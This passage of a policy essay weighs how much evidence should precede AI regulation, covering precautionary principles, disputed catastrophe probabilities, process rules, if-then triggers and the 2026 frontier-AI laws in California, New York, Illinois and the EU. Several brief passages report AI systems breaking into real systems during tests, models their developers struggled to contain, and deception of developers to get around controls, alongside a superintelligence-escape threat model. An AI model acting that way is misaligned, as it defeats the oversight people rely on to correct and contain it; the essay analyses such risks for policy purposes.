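| Both of these changes | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 100% |
| The possible loss is modest | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 50% |

In the fourth case, the measure would break even only if the harm were certain. If it cost any more or were any less effective, no evidence of danger could justify it. In the last case, the measure is justified only if the harm is more likely than not, which is roughly the standard many people have in mind when they ask for evidence before regulation. That standard is sensible for a modest harm but far too strict for a catastrophe that a cheap measure could prevent.

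Advocates of precaution often emphasize L and neglect r. Restricting a few developers averts little if other developers can build the same system, or if criminals can use open models, as many did in the cyberattacks of 2026. Representative Lofgren's letters about SB 1047 cited the lack of evidence for mass casualties, which concerns p, and the lack of usable tests, which concerns r. They also warned that companies would share fewer models, which concerns C. Her case could therefore succeed even if Senator Wiener was right that the danger was real.

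The cost of a measure should include the benefits it delays. If a restriction holds up a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, those lives belong in C, as the victims of an AI disaster belong in L. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, accepts this in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, but argues that it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" if the time is used to control a risk that everyone will die. He may be right, but that depends on how long the delay is and whether it would reduce the risk.

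The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives as equal to the certain loss of ten. Many people would give up more to avoid the larger disaster, because a society can recover from ten deaths more easily than from a thousand. Their threshold is therefore lower. The formula also does not account for who bears the harm. Patients who wait longer for a drug may not be the people the delay protects, and a positive total does not make this fair.

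### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to calculating thresholds. Its general idea is that uncertainty about a danger does not justify ignoring it, but its versions differ greatly in what they require.

The 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* contains the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This rules out requiring 100% certainty before acting, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

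In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the weak version of the principle a truism, but a useful one, because people and companies do sometimes demand certainty. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem. Most careful critics of AI regulation do not demand certainty. Lofgren asked for a sound evidentiary basis, so the Rio wording alone does not refute her.

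Strong versions of the precautionary principle require the people who create a risk to prove that it is acceptable. In 1998 a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, declared that whoever proposes an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. A European conference on the seas went further, saying that if the worst case is serious enough, even "a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

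Sunstein objects in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Because there are risks on every side, it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Suppose a new model might help criminals break into hospital computer systems and might also help hospitals find the flaws that criminals use. The principle forbids releasing the model, because that creates a possible risk to health, and it forbids withholding the model for the same reason.

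Sunstein argues that people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing something they have more than missing a gain of the same size, and they overlook the side effects of regulation. Countries that endorse precaution in general therefore apply it selectively. Europe, for example, was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein proposes balancing costs against benefits instead.

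Sunstein's objection works better against a rule that treats every imaginable risk as a reason to stop than against one that only decides who has to produce the evidence. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version partly because it makes companies research the risks of their own products. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a maker may prefer not to look for risks if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The encyclopedia also points out that a maker who has the burden of proof only has to meet some agreed standard, not prove absolute safety. Anthropic's former policy, which treated a model as dangerous unless tests could show otherwise, gave the company a reason to test thoroughly.

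The encyclopedia also summarizes a more detailed defense by the philosopher Daniel Steel. Steel starts from the weak idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. A usable version of the principle has to specify the harm, the evidence that the harm could occur, and the precaution. It also has to meet a consistency condition, which forbids it from recommending against its own precaution, and an efficiency condition, which requires choosing the cheapest precaution it can consistently recommend.

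Steel answers Sunstein by requiring rules to be consistent. The rule "if anyone can describe how a policy might kill a million people, do not adopt it" fails this test. Someone can describe how releasing a biology model might do this by helping a terrorist, and someone else can describe how withholding it might do so by delaying a vaccine, so the rule forbids both. Steel would therefore ask for stronger evidence, such as a plausible mechanism with experimental support. If only the danger from terrorists meets this standard, the rule favors restricting the model. If a filter on dangerous requests would work as well as a ban and cost less, efficiency favors the filter.

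Steel's approach makes the precautionary principle usable, but decision makers must first choose a safety target. They then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Steel's efficiency requirement favors the least burdensome way to reach the target, but it doesn't test whether the target is worth the burden. If the dangers of acting and of not acting are equally well supported by evidence, any standard will accept both or neither. A decision maker then has to compare the sizes of the two losses, as Sunstein recommends.

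### Choices that nobody can undo

The Rio Declaration singles out irreversible damage, and economists have a separate reason to do the same. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land whose future value is uncertain. People who wait can still develop the land later, but they can't undo the development. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, an irreversible step has an extra drawback, because it destroys their chance to use what they learn. This is true even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

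Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights, and there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. Publishing them brings society a gain of 10 if the model is safe and a loss of 20 if it is dangerous. The expected result is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Publishing seems worthwhile. But suppose a year of research would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and waiting a year would reduce the gain from a safe model to 8. The developer could then publish only if the model proved safe, for an expected gain of

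0.7 × 8 = 5.6

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting has a much higher one. This advantage depends on the assumptions that nobody can recall the weights and that the research will answer the question. There would be less reason to wait if the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble. And if the research were certain to teach nothing, waiting would delay publication by a year for no benefit.

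The same reasoning counts against rules that are hard to repeal. A law can create an agency whose staff want to keep it open and companies that profit from the barriers the law puts in front of rivals. It can also drive away the people who know how to build the technology. Cochrane's complaint that fear shut off nuclear power "for a generation" is about a mistake that took decades to correct. Repealing a rule also doesn't help a patient who died while it delayed a treatment. If a legislature expects to learn a lot in the next two years, it should be reluctant to pass a permanent ban and more willing to pass a rule that expires unless renewed.

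These two kinds of irreversibility are not always equally serious. A bad law can last for decades, but people can usually still change it, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction. For lesser harms the comparison is closer. Waiting for more evidence keeps every option open only if the harm will arrive slowly and people can repair it, though those who call for waiting often assume that it always does. If a model's weights are about to become public, for example, letting that happen is the irreversible choice.

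### The dispute over probabilities of catastrophe

All these calculations need a value for p, and nobody agrees on one for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the published estimates are guesses and that governments should not base decisions on them.

There seem to be only a few ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but there is no record of similar events from which to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Astronomers can combine physical theory with thousands of observed small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgments, which vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human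 extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with good forecasting records. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

A measure with a 0.5% threshold, as in the original example, would be worthwhile by the experts' median estimate but not by the other group's. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

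A good forecasting record does not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will greatly exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk, but such events almost never happen, so the error hardly affects the score. With one common scoring method, it would take something like 100 million forecasts to tell with 95% confidence which forecaster was better.

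Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them aside because they think those who want to restrict freedom must justify their own numbers. That is a defensible view about political legitimacy, but it is a one-sided way to find the most likely value of p, because a decision maker would want to correct for errors in both directions.

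Bengio instead wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", because the stakes are so high and nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI system behave as intended. This follows from the formula if L is enormous and some available measure would avert a fair share of it. The threshold is then very low, and only strong evidence of safety could bring p below it. But this does not show that any particular measure is justified. If a treaty to slow AI development would fail, or would give the lead to a less careful country, r could be close to zero, or even negative, in which case high stakes would count against the treaty.

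Narayanan and Kapoor develop that objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that limiting who can build powerful AI might make catastrophe more likely, because many applications would then depend on a few models and share their weaknesses. They say people don't know how large such a policy's effect would be, or even whether it would help or hurt. This uncertainty is a serious problem for confident calculations on both sides. A reader of their 2024 essay pointed out that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't also be confident that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction.

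Averaging estimates also gives a reason not to set aside high ones because they are uncertain. Suppose a minister trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the risk at 3% and the other at 0.01%. The average is about 1.5%, almost all of it from the higher figure. Unless the minister has a reason to give the higher estimate very little weight, wide disagreement is a reason to act as if the risk were substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that neither adviser has earned any trust on this question, so an average of their figures is meaningless.

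*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* shows that estimates of AI risk can be arbitrary but are hard to do without. Scott Alexander notes that about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Alexander agrees that such comparisons don't settle the question. The post responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should therefore "take the plunge". Alexander objects that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". A government that declines to estimate the risk and then permits everything has acted as if the risk were low.

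An enormous L also shouldn't decide everything. Some people count all the future generations who would never be born as part of the loss from extinction. If that loss is infinite, any measure with the slightest chance of preventing extinction is worth any finite sacrifice, even if the danger is made up. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. The formula is useful only for finite losses and for dangers with some evidence or theory behind them.

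### Deciding when p is unknown

Some decision rules need no probabilities. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without the measure and 801 with it (the 800 that it fails to avert plus its cost of 1). Maximin therefore selects the measure, as it does any measure for which the loss averted, rL, is greater than the cost, C. This is the threshold formula with p set to 100%, so using maximin amounts to treating the harm as certain. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, because following it means acting as if nature were trying to hurt us.

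According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the decision maker cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes, and the dangers are realistic. The condition about gains is hard to meet for AI in general, because people care a lot about new medicines and cheaper goods. It is easier to meet for a narrow decision, such as whether a public chatbot should give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. Few people would miss that help, and the worst outcome of providing it is terrible.

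Another rule, minimax regret, works out how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which that maximum regret is smallest. If the harm is real, a government that did nothing loses 199 more than it had to, which is the 200 that the measure would have averted minus its cost of 1. If there was never any danger, a government that acted wasted 1. The rule therefore favors acting. In general, it favors a measure when rL is more than twice C, which is the threshold formula with p set to 50%. Unlike maximin, it gives some weight to wasted effort, but it still treats every danger on the list as equally likely to be real or imaginary. Both rules therefore depend on someone first removing the fanciful dangers, which takes a rough judgment of probability.

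A better approach is to calculate the threshold first and then ask whether p could plausibly be on the other side of it. This requires much less knowledge than estimating p. People who put the risk at 0.38% and people who put it at 3% can both support a measure that is justified at any risk above 0.001%, and both can oppose one that is justified only above 60%. Their disagreement matters only when the threshold is between 0.38% and 3%. The calculation still needs figures for r, L and C, but evidence about the cost of a measure is often better than evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

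Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice. They want governments to prefer robust policies, which would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. Their best examples are "no regret" policies, such as helping software makers use AI to defend their products. If a policy's other benefits match or exceed its cost, C is zero or less, and the policy is worthwhile even if p is zero.

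But a government that adopted only policies that are useful even if the risk is low would be badly underprotected if the risk were high. The reader who criticized the 2024 essay also suggested that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. Some of the measures that could help most in that case are too expensive to pass the low-risk test. Officials considering those measures can't avoid arguing about p, and they should say what range they believe and why.

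Policymakers also have options between doing nothing and imposing the most expensive measure. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Each step costs more than the last, so it needs a higher probability of harm or a larger potential loss to justify it. The early steps can also produce evidence for deciding on the later ones.

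## Which measures can be justified before harm is measured?

Before anyone has measured a serious harm, governments can justify measures that produce evidence about AI, and people on most sides of the debate accept this. They disagree about measures that limit what developers may build or release. By December 2026, three American states had passed frontier-model laws that rely almost entirely on disclosure and reporting. The European Union went further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks.

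### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules help to improve that understanding.

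If a legislature bans a harmless model, society loses the model's benefits and learns little about what the model would have done. Requiring the developer to publish its test results instead would take some staff time, but everyone would learn something, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 such measures, none of which depends on which AI risk turns out to matter. One is a government institute to study risks. Nine are documentation requirements. Developers would register their frontier models and describe the models' intended uses, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. They would also report their own risk assessments, an independent assessor's findings, their plans for reducing risks, and what they observed after release. Two more measures would open these documents to regulators and (with redactions) the public, and let courts compare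 a developer's documents with its competitors'. The last three are labels on AI-made content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents.

Companies now have a reason not to write dangers down, because the records could be used against them in court. If they had a duty to document dangers, failing to do so would no longer protect them, and a company whose precautions looked careless compared with a rival's would be more exposed to lawsuits.

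A small change of wording can turn a process rule into a substantive one. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models in their possession. Casper and colleagues would only require them to document whether they have a procedure for doing so. A developer with no procedure could comply by saying so, which takes very little effort but leaves no way to shut the model down.

### How far Bommasani and colleagues agree

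*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complain that its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, are so vague that nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. Opponents of regulation could then say indefinitely that the work was unfinished.

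In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 colleagues published a more specific plan in the journal *Science*. They want governments to encourage developers to have outsiders test models before release and to publish how much time and access the testers had. Large companies would have to tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments would monitor harm after release. The plan would also give independent researchers legal protection. Researchers who test a model's safeguards have to try to break them, which usually violates the developer's terms of service and can get them banned or sued.

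In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said the purpose was to produce evidence faster and "avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance" in the past.

The two groups therefore largely agree on the main question. Both would immediately adopt measures that produce evidence, and both accept that limited evidence can be a reason to hold back a more drastic rule.

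Casper and colleagues would still require outside assessments by law, while Bommasani and colleagues speak of incentives. Bommasani and colleagues also want research to focus on marginal risk, and they warn against using the amount of computing power used in training as the only test of which models a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for danger but think this hardly matters for a process rule, because at worst some company does unnecessary paperwork.

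Neither group says how much evidence would justify a highly committal rule. The amount depends on the possible loss under the threshold formula, so no single "high" standard suits every risk.

### Resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's dangers before people use it. They therefore put little trust in risk analysis or precaution. They think liability works better, but it can discourage innovation, and courts often cannot tell what caused a harm. They prefer resilience, which means acting in advance so that a shock does less damage and society recovers from it.

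Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help however AI develops. These include strengthening the free press, hiring more technical experts in government, building early warning systems, and helping software makers defend their products with AI. They also support transparency requirements, reporting of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Casper and colleagues list too. Like Casper and colleagues, they use the term "evidence-seeking policies" for rules that help governments monitor how people use AI and how it fails.

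Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do no harm if their assumptions prove wrong, but their support for open models is harder to reconcile with that standard than their other proposals are. They argue that wide access to AI prevents a few companies from becoming single points of failure, but they admit that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so changing course would affect only later models.

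The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 are consistent with both sides of this debate. Organizations that had fixed old flaws were much safer, as an advocate of resilience would expect, but many of the attackers used open models.

### Limits before proof of harm

Other people want to stop some AI development without waiting for evidence of harm. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that such systems can be built safely.

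The best argument for this position is that process rules produce evidence about systems that already exist. If the first superintelligent system escaped human control, that evidence would come too late, so only a ban beforehand could work.

Yoshua Bengio made a related argument about speed in an interview with Transformer, published when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. He said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He cited AI-assisted hacking, where models' abilities had grown faster than companies' ability to detect and block misuse. In the interview, he argued for an international agreement, which he thinks is in countries' own interest, as it was with nuclear weapons, but he did not call for a halt. Later in 2026, reports of unreleased models that their developers struggled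 to contain made the argument about speed more persuasive than it had been in 2024.

Opponents of the prohibition have two good replies. First, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so stopping their spread would take unprecedented international coordination. Second, the condition for lifting the prohibition is vague. Experts have disagreed about AI risk for years, partly because they start from different views of how technology develops, so a ban that lasts until they agree could be permanent. Supporters could answer this second objection by naming the experiments that would change their minds, but they would also have to explain how researchers could run those experiments without building what the ban forbids.

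### What the laws required in December 2026

California's current law, SB 53, grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom consulted after the veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law left out SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible.

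SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

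*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The report notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

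New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration for large developers on November 10, 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The legislature had first passed a stricter bill, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised for barring companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The rewritten act follows California's disclosure model instead.

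Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without supervision, or escaping control.

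The duties apply even if no such disaster has happened, so all three legislatures rejected the idea that governments must wait for measured harm. They did accept a form of the marginal-risk argument, because the definition excludes harm from information that is already public. The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $1,000 from each of two million people in separate frauds, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold.

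The EU's AI Act has a wider reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and officials can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that, unlike the American states, the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as risks.

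A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and not to release a model that exceeds it. This commitment is close to a substantive rule, but each company proposes its own level.

The United States had no general federal law on private AI systems as of November 4, 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). A June executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Companies may refuse, and the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White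 House finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

| | Status in December 2026 | Main duties before any harm | Power to block or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | No |
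| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Similar, plus registration | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| US executive order | In force | None; testing is voluntary | No |

The federal government did impose one abrupt limit, an export control directive issued on June 12 that, CSIS reports, blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens. After a model proved able to find thousands of software flaws, an administration that had opposed state regulation as too burdensome adopted a stricter measure than any state had. Officials who have no process for judging dangerous models may wait longer and then act more drastically.

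### Do process rules cost little?

Casper and colleagues say that process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They do not estimate the cost. If compliance took ten full-time employees who cost $400,000 each, the total of $4 million would be 0.8% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 20% for one with revenue of $20 million. The revenue threshold in the American laws therefore helps greatly to keep the burden tolerable.

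Besides costing money, writing reports takes testing time away from the few people who know how to test frontier models. A 72-hour deadline falls while the same engineers are still trying to contain the incident. Different rules in each state add to the work, though Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. A bipartisan draft in Congress would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

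The companies' behavior suggests that the final rules cost them little. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then came out in support a month after the governor signed it. But a law also costs a company little if it requires little that the company was not already doing. Such a law has a low cost, C, in the threshold formula, but may avert only a tiny share, r, of the loss.

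A weak rule can also do harm by reassuring people. New York exempts its AI incident reports from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Some details are reasonably kept from attackers, but the exemption also prevents outside researchers from studying the reports, and the public may take the lack of published incidents as evidence of safety.

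Regulators who rely on reports of critical safety incidents will see few of the near misses that could give early warning, because state laws define these incidents narrowly. Under the RAISE Act, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does theft of a model's weights. When Claude models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt, so these break-ins would probably not have qualified on either ground. California's law also counts cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An absence of reports will therefore be weak evidence of safety. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

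Whistleblowers could fill part of this gap by revealing problems that a company has not reported. But late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who wrongly believes that the law covers them could lose their job for speaking up.

Opponents also fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones, and there is some evidence for this. California and New York let developers choose whether to have an outside audit, and Illinois then made audits compulsory. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires equally rigorous audits. *Trust but Verify* says that SB 53 "should not be the final chapter". Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce safety standards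 for companies.

But rules have also become weaker. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, and legislators removed an audit requirement that they had added to SB 53 in July 2025. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. CSIS finds that the heaviest proposals have failed while the more moderate ones have become law.

In response to the fear of a slippery slope, Casper and colleagues argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how democracy should work. This is mostly right, but incident reports record only harm, and no agency collects reports on the patients a model helped to diagnose. Lawmakers who see only incident reports could overestimate the danger relative to the benefits. A government that collects evidence of harm should therefore also collect evidence of benefits, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for research funding.

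Even so, these costs look small compared with the possible losses, at least for companies that can afford to train frontier models. The conservative-leaning AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The objection that process rules achieve too little is currently better supported than the objection that they cost too much.

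### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies in advance which finding will trigger which action. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example: if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it. The developer does not have to add the safeguard until a test finds the ability.

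People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects no model to reach the trigger can accept it because they think it will impose no burden, and someone who expects a model to reach the trigger next year can accept it because they think the protection will arrive in time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the approach for this reason and note that governments already use it in disaster and fiscal policy. The rule also prevents people from explaining away an unwelcome result, because everyone has said beforehand what the result would mean.

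The main danger is that the trigger fires too late. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it solves 40% of a set of hacking challenges, and that scores double every four months. The developer runs the test every three months and needs five months to build a safeguard. A model could pass the trigger the day after a test, so up to eight months could go by before the safeguard is ready. Scores double twice in that time. The trigger therefore has to be no higher than

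40% ÷ 2² = 10%

In general, if D is the dangerous score, t the time between tests, b the time needed to respond and m the doubling time, the trigger should be no higher than

D / 2^((t + b)/m)

If the response were a new law that took two years to pass, the trigger would have to be below 0.4%. One lucky guess could set off a trigger that low, so false alarms would be common. A government can avoid this by passing the law in advance and having it take effect when the trigger is reached, which cuts the response time from years to weeks.

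Triggers based on measured harm activate last because someone must first notice and count the harm, as happened with the hacking tool Artex.

Testers can also miss an ability, or get a result that falls between "safe" and "dangerous", as Anthropic did before it rewrote its policy. A developer also might not carry out the action when the time comes. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google would not promise to automatically block the release of any model that had not passed an independent safety test.

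SB 53 gives voluntary commitments some legal force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A company that fears its next model will pass a trigger can therefore raise the trigger first, though outsiders would at least see the change.

### Who has to prove what in other industries

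In the United States, the maker of a new drug has to prove that it is safe and effective before selling it. Congress adopted the safety requirement in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate, although nobody had yet shown that it caused birth defects. Thalidomide injured thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had allowed it, and in 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work.

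Kelsey's decision is a strong example of acting because safety had not been proven. The same system also keeps useful drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Critics answer that the decline had begun before the law passed.

Aircraft makers likewise have to show that a new design meets safety standards before an airline can carry passengers in it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the makers' own employees do much of the checking. The agency approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

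Once the plane was in service, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to ground it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying. Two days after the second crash, the FAA's acting head said that a review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the plane. China and Europe had already grounded it, and the United States did so the next day. A strict test before release is not enough if regulators then demand proof of harm before they withdraw a product.

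American chemicals law long put the burden of proof on the government. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests. In 1991 a court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail. In 2007 the EU put the burden on companies instead. Those that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical a year have to register it with safety data to be allowed to sell it.

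American AI law is closer to the old chemical law than to drug approval, since a developer can release a frontier model without proving that it is safe. The 30-day federal review is also weaker than the one for drugs. A company must also wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people, but the FDA can stop the trial during that time.

One reason not to copy drug approval outright is that a drug trial tests one product at a set dose for a particular disease, while people use a frontier model for millions of purposes, and no test can show that all of them are safe. A developer could still have to prove a narrower claim, such as that its safeguards stop novices from getting help with biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that society should not accept AI's most important outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather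 than verifiable evidence".

The 1976 chemical law had another defect that is especially relevant to AI. The EPA usually had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that exposure was widespread, before it could order the maker to run tests. If nobody had studied a chemical, the agency often lacked the evidence it needed to order them. Congress removed this obstacle in 2016.
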